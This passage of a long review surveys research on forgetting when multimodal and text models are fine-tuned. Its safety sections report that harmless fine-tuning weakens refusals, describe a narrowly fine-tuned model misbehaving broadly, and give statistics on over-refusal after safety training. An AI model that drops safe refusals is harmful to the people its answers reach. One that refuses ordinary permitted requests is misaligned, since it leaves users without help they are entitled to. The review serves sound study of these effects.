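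Tang and colleagues then built a system that sends requests with similar wording to the same group of LoRA modules and keeps the groups separate. On a series of six image tasks, grouping alone raised the final average from 53.3% to 66.4% with the same number of added weights. Grouping by wording also separates tasks that differ in content, so protecting formats may account for only part of that gain.

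Chen and colleagues, whose SEFE method rests on the distinction between superficial and essential forgetting, tried to treat the two separately. For superficial forgetting, they varied the answer styles. For essential forgetting, they located the largest 2% of the entries in each finished task's weight update and penalized later changes at those positions. These are average scores on eight tasks that LLaVA-1.5 learned in sequence with LoRA:

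| Training | Directly after each task | After all eight tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 70.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |
| With varied answer styles | 68.1 | 47.9 | 20.3 |
| With varied styles and the penalty | 69.0 | 58.6 | 10.5 |

Varied styles removed 8.4 points of the drop, and the penalty removed another 9.8. These figures don't measure the superficial and essential parts of the drop, because the penalty holds weights in place whether they store facts or habits. In a more informative example, the model had to mark an object with a box. Without the penalty, it drew a box in the correct format that overlapped poorly with the right one, as the erasure account predicts. The overlap was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.90 with the penalty.

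### A shared shift and a slow erosion

Both accounts can be true of the same model. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separated the two processes in text-only models. They taught a small model facts about two groups of invented people, drawing each group's answers from a separate list. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, then partly recovered while the model learned the new facts, although none of the old facts appeared again in training. Recall then slowly declined.

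Before a language model assigns probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The team split the change in the logits of each old fact a after t training steps into two parts:

zₐ(t) − zₐ(0) = c(t) + vₐ(t)

The common part c(t) is the average change over all the old facts of the same kind, such as home towns. The remainder vₐ(t) is specific to each fact. Suppose the model's logits for one person's home town are 8 for Boston, 6 for Denver and 5 for Lagos, and Lagos is one of the towns used in the new facts. If the common part adds 5 to Lagos, its logit rises to 10 and the model answers "Lagos", but it still ranks Boston above Denver. Subtracting the common part restores the right answer, Boston.

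When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part from the real logits, the collapse disappeared and only the much slower decline remained. That decline comes from the changes specific to each fact and is the closest thing to observed erasure in these experiments.

The collapse reversed on its own because of normalization, which rescales the model's internal vectors to a fixed length. When the part they share is large, the part that distinguishes one fact from another has to be small. Once the model has to tell the new facts apart, training shrinks the shared part, and the old facts become readable again.

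The team found a similar collapse in OLMo 2, a pretrained model with a billion weights. They removed the single strongest direction from the update of each weight matrix, and most of the old facts returned. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In one version of the experiment, the model learned the manufacturers of real products and never recovered the old facts during training, but the edit still restored most of them. A score that stays low therefore does not prove that the knowledge was erased. The edit also removed some of the new facts, and the team tried it on only one pretrained model.

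### A score of 0.04 after robot training

Robot control is a hard test for both accounts. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights on recordings of robot movements. Its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a certain object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the training overwrote the features the model needs to answer questions about images.

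The number does not fit that conclusion well. The answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", so a model that could no longer recognize anything would still get about 50% by guessing. It could only answer yes or no and be wrong almost every time if it knew the right answers and gave the opposite.

The meaning also depends on the metric, which the paper does not specify. Researchers usually report POPE results as accuracy or as F1. With "yes" as the positive answer, TP as the objects correctly reported, FP as those wrongly reported and FN as those missed, F1 is:

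F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Different kinds of failure would give these scores:

| Behaviour | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 67% |
| Always answers "no" | 50% | 0% |
| Gives no usable answer | 0% | 0% |

If 0.04% is an accuracy, the model almost never gave a usable answer. If it is an F1 score, it could also mean that the model answered "no" to nearly everything. Either way, the score reflects a failure to answer properly and doesn't measure how much the model still recognized.

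The training method makes unusable text likely. In the paper's standard design, a separate network computes the robot's movements from the language model's final internal vectors, and the loss counts only errors in those movements. The loss does not keep the vectors in a form that the output layer can turn into words, so the text could become nonsense even if the vectors still represented the objects in the picture. This would differ from an answer bias, because this training included no written answers.

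Two of the paper's results do suggest deeper damage than a changed habit of answering. The team repeated the training with equal amounts of robot data and general image questions, and the general scores still fell steeply, although the questions should have preserved the model's habit of answering in words. They also built a system of two copies of the model, one frozen and one trainable, in which the trainable copy can use the frozen one's internal vectors. It completed 64.5% of simulated robot tasks, compared with 58.8% when both copies were trainable. With a version of Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 58.4% and 49.0%. The compared systems are the same size, so the frozen copy apparently supplied something that training would have damaged. However, success at moving objects only indirectly measures a model's knowledge of images.

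When Zhu and colleagues trained only the MLP of Qwen2.5-VL on counting, its scores fell to 0.1% on both AI2D, a test on science diagrams, and ScienceQA. After later training on pathology questions, the scores were 81.0% and 80.3%, slightly higher than before the counting training. Yu and colleagues did not try to recover the robot model's abilities, which might not return in the same way because its training was so different.

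### What would prove erasure

To prove that an ability was erased, testers would have to rule out every way it could remain without showing in the model's answers. For the robot model, they could start by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", regardless of the text the model would write. If "yes" is no more probable for pictures that contain the object than for pictures that don't, neither a broken answer format nor a constant preference for "no" can explain the failure.

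The information might still exist inside the model without reaching the output. To check, testers can train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal vectors whether the object is present. They should do the same with the starting model, because if the classifier fails on both, the result is not evidence of forgetting.

The last step is to retrain the model briefly on some of the old material and test it on the rest. This works best with arbitrary facts, because learning the home towns of some invented people doesn't help a model guess those of others. With a general skill such as chart reading, the retraining examples can teach the skill afresh, so a higher score might reflect new learning rather than recovery. Testers therefore need to give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill. If the adapted model learns no faster than that model, and the earlier checks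 also found no sign of the skill, the skill is gone for practical purposes.

None of the multimodal assistant studies described here ran all of these checks. Google's reports on MedGemma do not include them either, so the model's lower scores on MMLU-Pro could reflect erased knowledge, weaker reasoning or a change in how it answers.

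## Loss of instruction following and of safe refusals

A model can keep its knowledge and still become a worse assistant. Users also expect it to follow instructions about the form of an answer, keep track of a conversation, admit uncertainty and decline harmful requests. Specialist training data rarely include examples of these behaviours. For example, a set of questions about skin photographs may consist entirely of single exchanges, each with a reasonable request and a short, confident answer. A model can fit such data without counting words, recalling an earlier turn or saying that a photograph is too blurred to judge.

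Fine-tuning is especially likely to weaken refusals. A refusal and a helpful answer usually differ from the first word, so each training example that opens with an answer can make the model slightly less likely to refuse, even when a request is harmful.

Few studies have measured instruction following and safe refusals in multimodal assistants before and after training on harmless specialist data. Much of the evidence comes from the earlier training step that adds vision to a language model, or from tests without images.

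### Following instructions and holding a conversation

Choi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL had lost instruction following but little knowledge. They compared six assistants with text-only reference models, and the assistants scored 1.8 to 18.7 points lower on IFEval. The worst, Molmo2-O, failed 126 prompts that its reference model had passed and passed only 25 that the reference model had failed.

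They explain the loss through attention. At each position, a model's attention weights add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing earlier is relevant. Models tend to put it on one of the first tokens, which researchers call an attention sink. Choi and colleagues argue that training with images weakens the sink, so attention spreads to irrelevant tokens and the model loses track of exact wording. They measured the strength of the sink in each text-only reference model:

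S = median of log( a / (1 − a) )

Here a is the share of attention on the most attended position. A share of 0.5 gives S = 0, and a share of 0.9 gives S = 2.2. Across the six assistants, a weaker sink almost always went with a larger IFEval loss (rank correlation 0.97). But the six share only four reference models, so the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. In a wider set of 17 pairs, the correlation was 0.88. The training recipe also matters, since two assistants with the same reference model, Qwen3-8B, lost 5.4 and 1.8 points.

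Another likely cause is training data that never specify a format. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-type assistants on questions about 5,000 photographs, using versions of the data with and without an instruction about the form of each answer. They then had the models classify sentences using labels defined in the instructions, such as "foo" for a positive film review. The label doesn't affect how easy the review is to understand, so errors with unusual labels show a failure to follow the instruction.

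Almost all the trained models did worse than the original language models, but those trained with format instructions tended to follow instructions better than those trained without them. The instructions helped even though 17 of the 100 answers checked broke the instruction they were meant to demonstrate.

The available IFEval results on specialist training come from text-only models such as KMed-31B and Meditron. KMed-31B lost little. Meditron had a general loss, most of which its developers recovered by adding general data. There is even less evidence on conversation. LLaVA-Med became worse at chat after training on captions alone, but its test used separate questions, so it did not measure whether the model could keep track of earlier turns.

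### Admitting uncertainty

McLaughlin and colleagues also measured how often medical models and their general counterparts avoid committing to a diagnosis. They asked six versions of a question about each of 400 images, covering brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and breast cancer. Half the images showed the disease. GPT-5.1 sorted the replies into correct, wrong and non-committal, the last group including refusals and anything else that did not clearly choose an answer. The results are percentages:

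| Model | Free answers: correct / wrong / non-committal | One-word answers: correct / wrong / non-committal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 45 / 35 / 20 | 45 / 34 / 22 |
| MedGemma | 36 / 27 / 38 | 68 / 32 / 1 |
| LLaVA | 17 / 11 / 72 | 58 / 42 / 0 |
| LLaVA-Med | 47 / 42 / 11 | 52 / 48 / 0 |

When allowed to answer freely, the two medical models differed from their counterparts in opposite directions. LLaVA-Med gave definite answers far more often than LLaVA, but only 53% of them were correct, barely better than guessing. Its share of wrong answers was almost four times LLaVA's. Medical training may not explain all of this difference, because the comparison was between LLaVA-Med 1.5 and LLaVA 1.6.

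MedGemma hedged more than Gemma 3, but it doesn't seem to have hedged mainly on the images it would have got wrong. It got 57% of its definite free-form answers right, compared with 68% of all its answers when it had to reply in one word. Asking for one word also removed almost all its hedging, so hospital software that asks for a single label would get one for nearly every image.

Developers can directly train a model to admit uncertainty. *CRAFT* (2026) describes training Hulu-Med, a medical assistant with 4 billion weights, on degraded images for which the desired answer was "unknown". The model then gave that answer more often, but it also began to give definite answers in some cases where it had previously abstained.

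### Refusals after visual instruction tuning

The first clear evidence that harmless-looking image training weakens refusals came from Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They gave the same text requests to assistants and to the language models inside them before image training. One test, XSTest, has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. The team counted a question as answered if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase:

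| Language model → assistant | Unsafe questions answered (%) | Safe questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA-1.5 | 9.5 → 26.5 | 74.0 → 91.2 |
| Vicuna 13B → LLaVA-1.5 | 5.5 → 10.0 | 75.2 → 85.2 |
| Llama 2 7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0 → 16.5 | 68.4 → 88.8 |

Image training made the assistants less safe, because they answered more harmful requests, but it also made them refuse fewer harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this improvement.

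A classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples as unsafe, and Zong and colleagues repeated the training without them. The smaller LLaVA then answered 22.5% of the unsafe questions, still more than twice as many as Vicuna. The larger one answered 6.5%, only two questions more than its language model. Zong and colleagues conclude that cleaning the data only partly restores safety, but on this test that is clear only for the smaller model.

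### Medical models and harmful requests

Medical training has no consistent effect on refusals. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. The models controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 written instructions to breach medical ethics, for example by ignoring an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles.

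The medical models' violation rate was on average 3.4 percentage points lower than their counterparts', a difference well within chance, and it was lower in only seven of the 14 pairs. The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma had more violations than Gemma 3 in the 4-billion-weight version and fewer in the 27-billion text-only version. The choice of starting model probably matters more than the medical training, since rates across all 72 models in the study ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

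Two other text studies found losses. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which covers ten kinds of high-risk medical request, fine-tuning raised the unsafe response rate of a Qwen2.5 model from 20.7% to 26.9%. A medical version of Llama 3.1 got only slightly worse, so the fine-tuning recipe evidently matters. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning on MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, refusal rates on tests of harmful requests fell to between 62% and 67%.

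None of these tests used images. The small MedGemma can read X-rays, but its result here doesn't show how it would respond to a harmful request about a picture.

### Harmless fine-tuning of text models

Text-only experiments give a clearer view of cause and effect, because the researchers train the models themselves. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two models on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, the general instruction set. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, and tested its knowledge with MMLU:

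| Model and weights trained | Harmful requests answered (%): before → 100 → 5,000 examples | MMLU: before → 100 → 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all | 6.2 → 75.4 → 71.2 | 68.6 → 55.0 → 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2 → 2.4 → 44.8 | 68.6 → 68.2 → 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all | 7.3 → 63.6 → 57.9 | 74.3 → 69.7 → 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3 → 4.5 → 9.1 | 74.3 → 74.2 → 71.7 |

The second row is the better evidence that refusals can disappear while knowledge remains. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, Llama lost 3.3 points on MMLU but complied with harmful requests seven times as often as before. Full training on 5,000 examples produced the most striking figures, but they are the least informative for a careful developer because Llama's MMLU score also fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, which shows that the training ruined the model in general.

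LoRA protected refusals here, at least with little data, whereas Zong and colleagues found LoRA versions of LLaVA less safe than fully fine-tuned ones. They attribute this to LoRA picking up the few unsafe training examples more readily. Consistent with this, removing those examples closed most of the gap for the smaller LLaVA.

The loss of safe refusals also depends on the subject of the training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained a Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests, then used LoRA to teach it one of three skills. The model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests after learning school mathematics, 46.4% after programming, and 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative. All three datasets were harmless, so a developer can't predict the damage by checking the data for harmful content.

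### Why refusals weaken

One explanation is that the model still recognizes a harmful request but a stronger tendency to answer overrides the refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by reading the logits of two groups of words at every layer, those that open a refusal and those that open a compliant answer:

m = highest refusal-word logit − highest compliance-word logit

The model refuses if the refusal logit is higher than the compliance logit after the final layer. After training on 100 harmless examples, the refusal logit still rose through the later layers, but the compliance logit rose higher. This resembles the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found in models that seemed to have forgotten facts.

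Recovery was also fast. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers to zero in a model trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for a model trained on 5,000. Ten examples can hardly teach a model what is harmful, so it had probably kept that knowledge. It could instead have learned to refuse far more often in general, which the knowledge tests Guo and colleagues ran after the recovery would not reveal.

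They also copied internal vectors from the safe model into the weakened one. Copying the final layer's vector restored 96.9% of the original m, which they take as evidence that the final layer causes the change. This evidence is weak because the model computes its next word almost directly from that vector, so copying it would restore the old answer no matter which layer was damaged.

Refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in the last layer's down matrix, compared with only 1.2 times for science questions. Zhu and colleagues limited forgetting in multimodal assistants by freezing the down matrices. This might also protect refusals, but they did not test it.

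A second account describes a gradual drift in the model's weights. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a model on harmful data and took the resulting change in its weights as a harmful direction. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far its weights moved along such directions. The movement grew throughout training, and a safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. Most of the fall came late, after the weights had drifted a long way.

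However, the drift may not be specifically harmful, because the harmful direction also includes the general effect on the weights of supervised training on questions and answers, which harmless training would share. The comparison with a safe direction doesn't rule this out, since Wang and colleagues obtained that direction with a different training method.

Evidence from models that handle more than text is limited. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that assistants that process sound could still detect harm after training had suppressed their refusals. This supports the override account, but the researchers had specially selected the harmless recordings, so the result does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse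 can also make it answer harmful ones, although ordinary harmless data did only modest damage in the tests.

### When the training data are harmful

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA to train the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to give harmful answers in image conversations about one narrow subject. Another model scored the trained model's replies to unrelated questions from 0 (no misbehaviour) to 100. On questions with images, the score rose from 1.4 before training to 70.7 after it. On questions without images, the trained model scored 41.2.

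In ordinary domain adaptation, refusals weaken as a side effect of learning acceptable answers. In this experiment, the model copied bad behaviour from its training examples and extended it to other subjects, so its score is not an estimate of the effect of training on radiology questions. The experiment is still a warning about data quality, because the score with images was 39.1 when only a tenth of the examples were harmful.

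It also shows that a test without images can miss a problem. The version with the smallest LoRA matrices scored 39.1 with images but only 1.2 without them, which is about the same as the untrained model's score. Images may have brought out the behaviour more strongly because all the harmful training examples included them. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples reduced the score of 70.7 to 40.8, far short of a full recovery.

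### Safety examples and their cost

The most direct remedy is to keep refusals in the training data. Alssum and colleagues set aside safety examples equal to 5% of the new data, 250 for mathematics, and compared several ways of using them. In one method, dark experience replay, they also stored the logits z that the safe model had produced for each example. Training then minimizes:

L = task loss + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

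Here f(x) is the current model's logits for a stored request x, and λ sets the weight of the safety term. A second method, A-GEM, leaves the loss unchanged but corrects any update that would make the model worse on the stored examples. A third, learning without forgetting, uses no safety examples and instead keeps the model's final internal vectors on the new data close to those of the safe model. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests with unsafe answers, then the score on the new skill:

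| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |

All three methods preserved most refusals but slightly reduced skill. Replay's 2.8-point drop in mathematics amounts to 14 of 500 questions and could be due to chance.

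Replay can cause more needless refusals. Alssum and colleagues measured these only in runs where a tenth of the new data was harmful. After fine-tuning alone, the model refused about 1% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but with replay it refused between 8.9% and 16.1%. Learning without forgetting kept the rate at 3% or less, but that method failed when a fifth of the new data was harmful, and the model gave unsafe answers to 55.6% of harmful requests. It is therefore a reasonable choice only for developers who know that little of their data is harmful.

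For multimodal assistants, Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a safety training set of about 3,000 requests and answers on 2,000 images. About a third of the requests are harmless, so that the model is also trained to answer when it should. Developers can add the set to their usual training data or use it with some general examples in a short final training stage. Zong and colleagues report large safety gains with little or no loss of helpfulness.

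Later results with VLGuard are less encouraging. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Rong and colleagues' finding that training a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL on VLGuard raised refusals of harmless requests in one test from 21% to 95%. The proportion of refusals in the training data may be partly responsible. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) found that changing this proportion could produce excessive refusals, while improving the quality of the safety answers made little difference. With an unfavourable mix, LLaVA models rejected over 99% of harmful text requests but answered only about half of the harmless questions.

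Safety training can increase refusals of harmful requests without causing many needless refusals or large changes in general skills. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* trained models to refuse harmful requests both to answer questions about an image and to mark the location of something in it. On one set of harmful requests, refusals rose from 78.0% to 92.9% for questions and from 9.7% to 96.5% for marking. Needless refusals in the fields covered by the training stayed at or below 5.3%, and the general skills tested changed by no more than 3.5 points. Before this training, refusals had evidently depended on the form of the task, so developers who teach an assistant to outline tumours should also test whether it refuses harmful outlining requests.

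Adding a safety reminder to the prompt is easier than retraining, but Nakao and Takemoto found it a poor substitute. Across the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, a reminder to act responsibly lowered the average rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one of these models, the small MedGemma, refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

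## How learning rate, adapters and mixed data affect forgetting

*Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can avoid most forgetting with sensible training settings, without a special method. The paper makes a good case for low learning rates but a weaker one for LoRA, because other teams' models have lost a good deal of general ability when trained with it.

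### Familiar and new images, familiar and new questions

Li and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to name the object in a photograph. They turned ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million labelled training photographs into multiple-choice questions with four options, and instructed the model to reply with the letter of the image's class. To make the wrong options plausible, they used CLIP to find the five wrong classes closest to each image and drew three of them at random.

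They then grouped their tests by whether the images and the questions resembled the training data:

| | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question (name the class) | ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | Flowers102, Caltech101, Stanford Cars |
| New questions | ImageWikiQA | MMMU, VMCBench |

ImageWikiQA's questions use ImageNet photographs but require background knowledge, such as where an animal lives. MMMU and VMCBench cover many subjects and kinds of image.

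The team compared seven recipes, each with one pass through the training set. Learning rates are in the usual shorthand, in which 1e-5 means 0.00001. The last two columns give the change from the starting model in points:

| Weights trained | Learning rate | Target accuracy (%) | Familiar question, new images | New questions, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | 1e-5 | 91.6 | −16.6 | −33.6 |
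| Whole language model | 1e-6 | 91.4 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| Language model, LoRA | 1e-4 | 91.1 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Vision encoder | 1e-5 | 91.1 | −9.9 | −2.8 |
| Vision encoder | 1e-6 | 91.0 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| Projector | 1e-5 | 89.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Projector | 1e-6 | 86.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Training the whole language model at a learning rate of 1e-5 lowered average accuracy on new questions about new images from 61.8% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. At 1e-6, the average fell by only 1.5 points, and target accuracy was almost the same as at the higher rate. LLaVA's developers had updated their language model at 2e-5, so 1e-5 was not extreme.

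LoRA also prevented most of the damage, but it lost slightly more general ability than full training at the low learning rate. A developer who has the compute to train all the weights doesn't need LoRA to protect general abilities in this setting. Training only the projector caused the least forgetting, but the model also learned less.

The paper almost certainly mislabels the figures in the fourth column as results for new questions about familiar images. The gain of 1.1 points for the low-rate recipe matches a rise from 86.8% to 87.9% in another table for the familiar question on new images. For new questions about familiar images, the text reports a loss of 10.4 points with the same recipe. An earlier version, *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* (2026), has the same label and figures.

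The lower learning rate performed about as well as the higher one even without a very large training set. With 32,000 examples, the model reached 87.0% at 1e-6 and 87.5% at 1e-5. With 3,200 examples, it reached 82.0% and 81.8%, respectively, up from 80.1% before training.

A more serious limitation is that every test in the grid is multiple choice, like the training data. Training a model on letter answers is unlikely to stop it from answering with letters, so these tests could hardly detect the change in answer format that caused much of the forgetting in other studies. Li and colleagues did not test long answers, instruction following or refusals.

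### Microscopy, surgery and other models

To check whether the low-rate recipe works on specialist images, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two unusual collections. BSCCM contains microscope images of white blood cells under 23 kinds of lighting, and PitVis contains video frames from operations on the pituitary gland. The model had to choose the cell type or the surgical instrument from six options. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after 20,000 updates, with ImageNet for comparison:

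| Training set | Target task | New questions, new images |
|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | 18.2 → 84.3 | 61.8 → 61.2 |
| Surgical instruments | 25.6 → 51.3 | 61.8 → 61.6 |
| ImageNet | 80.1 → 89.9 | 61.8 → 59.5 |

The starting model did little better than chance at identifying cell types. Training raised its score by 66 points and lowered performance elsewhere by 0.6 points, so a large domain gain can evidently come with only a small loss. Training on ImageNet caused a slightly larger loss than training on either specialist set, although the model had far less to learn from it.

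The result depends somewhat on the starting model. With full training on ImageNet at a learning rate of 1e-6, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL lost nothing on new questions about new images, but LLaVA-1.5 fell from 41.5% to 37.7%.

Li and colleagues also ran one experiment with written answers instead of letters. They trained all the weights in the language part of the 3-billion-weight model for 80,000 updates on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions. The model's score fell from 75.2% to 74.2% on VMCBench and from 48.4% to 45.0% on the 900 validation questions of MMMU. The MMMU drop amounts to 31 questions and could be chance. The paper does not report how well the model learned PathVQA, so the experiment shows low forgetting but not whether the model learned enough to justify it.

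### New questions about familiar images

The low learning rate did not prevent forgetting in one part of the grid. After the model was trained at 1e-6 to name the objects in ImageNet photographs, its score on ImageWikiQA, a test of other questions about such photographs, fell from 53.35% to 42.95%.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to look for the class name whatever the question asked. To test this, they replaced one wrong option in each ImageWikiQA question with the name of the object in the image. For example, if the photograph shows a flamingo and the question asks where the bird lives, "flamingo" is now one of the wrong options.

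| | Ordinary options (%) | With the class name as a wrong option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.25 | 42.05 |
| After training | 42.95 | 5.55 |

The starting model also chose the class name by mistake, but far less often. After training, the score dropped well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have chosen the class name on most questions. It could still answer many of them correctly when the class name was not an option.

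This is strong evidence of an answer bias, but it does not fully explain the original ten-point loss. The ordinary questions do not include a class name among the options, so the bias must have worked less directly there, perhaps by drawing the model to the option most closely associated with the name. The model may also have lost some knowledge.

The repair supports the first explanation. Li and colleagues replaced half of the ImageNet examples with examples from one of three other datasets:

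- **Flowers102** asks the same kind of question about different images, and it helped only marginally.
- **OCR-VQA** asks about the text on book covers, and it helped more.
- **LLaVA-665K**, the general instruction set behind LLaVA-1.5, helped most.

Training on book covers does not teach a model where flamingos live, so the recovered answers probably draw on knowledge it still had. Practice in reading questions about other images was enough to restore these answers, without any new questions about ImageNet photographs.

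The team also varied the share of LLaVA-665K in the training mix from 0% to 70%. At 50%, the ImageWikiQA score improved markedly and ImageNet accuracy stayed within about a point of its level without mixing. Raising the share to 70% did not improve the ImageWikiQA score further. The 50% share is much larger than the 10% that recovered most of the general ability Meditron had lost, but Meditron's medical data were more varied than a single question repeated over a million times.

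Mixing works when the missing ingredient is variety, but it did not save the general scores of Yu and colleagues' robot model.

### Five fields in sequence

A hospital or company may adapt one model several times, so Li and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 on five fields in a row: remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance. This benchmark, MLLM-CL, uses PathVQA questions for medicine. In one simple method, they trained all the weights at a learning rate of 1e-6. In the other, they trained a new set of LoRA matrices for each field at 8e-5 and added them to the model's weights before the next field.

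These are the scores at the end of the sequence, when the developers kept no examples from earlier fields:

| Method | Remote sensing | Medicine | Driving | Science | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.3 | 28.3 | 15.6 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| LoRA, as the benchmark's makers reported it | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.8 | 18.7 | 70.4 |
| LoRA, new matrices for each field | 77.2 | 59.0 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 90.2 |
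| All weights at 1e-6 | 79.1 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 91.3 |

In the benchmark makers' LoRA run, the remote sensing score fell from 80.7 directly after training on that field to 26.8 by the end of the run. With full training at a low learning rate, it rose from 77.1 to 79.1. Keeping 20 examples from each earlier field hardly changed the results of full training, so the low learning rate prevented most of the forgetting.

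Both plain methods also did about as well as MR-LoRA, a more complicated system that keeps a separate adapter for each field and selects one for each request. MR-LoRA used the stored examples but finished only slightly ahead in three of the fields. The plain methods don't need stored examples, which is a practical advantage for hospitals, since they may not be allowed to keep old patient data for later training.

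The two LoRA rows differ by 50 points in both remote sensing and driving. Adding the LoRA matrices to the weights between fields seems too small a change to explain such a large gap, and the paper has no experiment that isolates the cause. The sequence also measures only how well the model retains what it learned in earlier fields, so it does not show what happened to the general abilities LLaVA-1.5 had before training on the first field.

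### Small learning rates in text models

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found the same advantage in text-only models, where a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general ability during specialist training and gave similar performance in the target domain. They also analyze the effect theoretically and use the analysis to derive token-adaptive loss reweighting, a training method that changes how much individual tokens count in the loss. This method balanced general ability and target-domain performance better than LoRA, L2 regularization (which penalizes large weights or large changes to them), or averaging the old and new weights. However, no method removed the trade-off, and a small learning rate alone did not always prevent a loss of general ability.

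A simple approximation makes the benefit of small changes plausible. Suppose that the starting model's weights are close to the best values for general tasks. If training then moves one weight by a distance d, the general loss rises by about:

½ · h · d²

Here h is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of the best value. The improvement on the new task, by contrast, is at first proportional to d. Moving half as far halves the early improvement but reduces the damage by three quarters. This is consistent with the ImageNet results, where the low-rate model reached almost the same target accuracy as the high-rate model. The high rate had therefore probably moved many weights further than the task required.

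### Where LoRA did not protect old abilities

LoRA has a reputation for limiting forgetting, and its 3-point loss on ImageNet supports it. Several other results do not.

In *Mind the Couch!*, Yang, Wang and Mou (2026) used LoRA to train two assistants, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, on 50,000 instructions about interior design. The task is to judge floor plans and pictures of rooms, for example by checking whether two pieces of furniture collide. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on spatial relations rose from 46.5% to 74.5%, but its score on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, fell from 64.3 to 58.2. Qwen2-VL's MMBench score fell further, from 81.0 to 72.5.

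Yang, Wang and Mou wanted to show that their method avoids this loss. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small module. This module measures distances and colours in the image and adds the result to the model's internal vectors. With it, LLaVA-1.5 reached 77.2% on spatial relations and kept an MMBench score of 64.1. The comparison is a little uneven, because the module receives exact measurements that the LoRA model has to infer from the image.

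The second failure comes from medicine. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA*, Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen assistant on Harvard-FairVLMed, an eye-medicine dataset, and then on PathVQA for 15 passes. When they retested it on the eye questions, the LoRA model had lost over half of its original accuracy. A version with several LoRA modules and a router that selects among them lost over 20%. Their own system, MedQwen, also uses a router but starts each module from a different part of the original weight matrix, and it lost about 5%.

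In a third case, *AWARe* (Liao, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports training LLaVA-1.5 on IconQA, a set of questions about abstract diagrams. General ability was measured with four sets of short-answer questions. LoRA lowered the average score from 61.1 to 44.8, and full fine-tuning lowered it to 0.1.

### Why the results disagree

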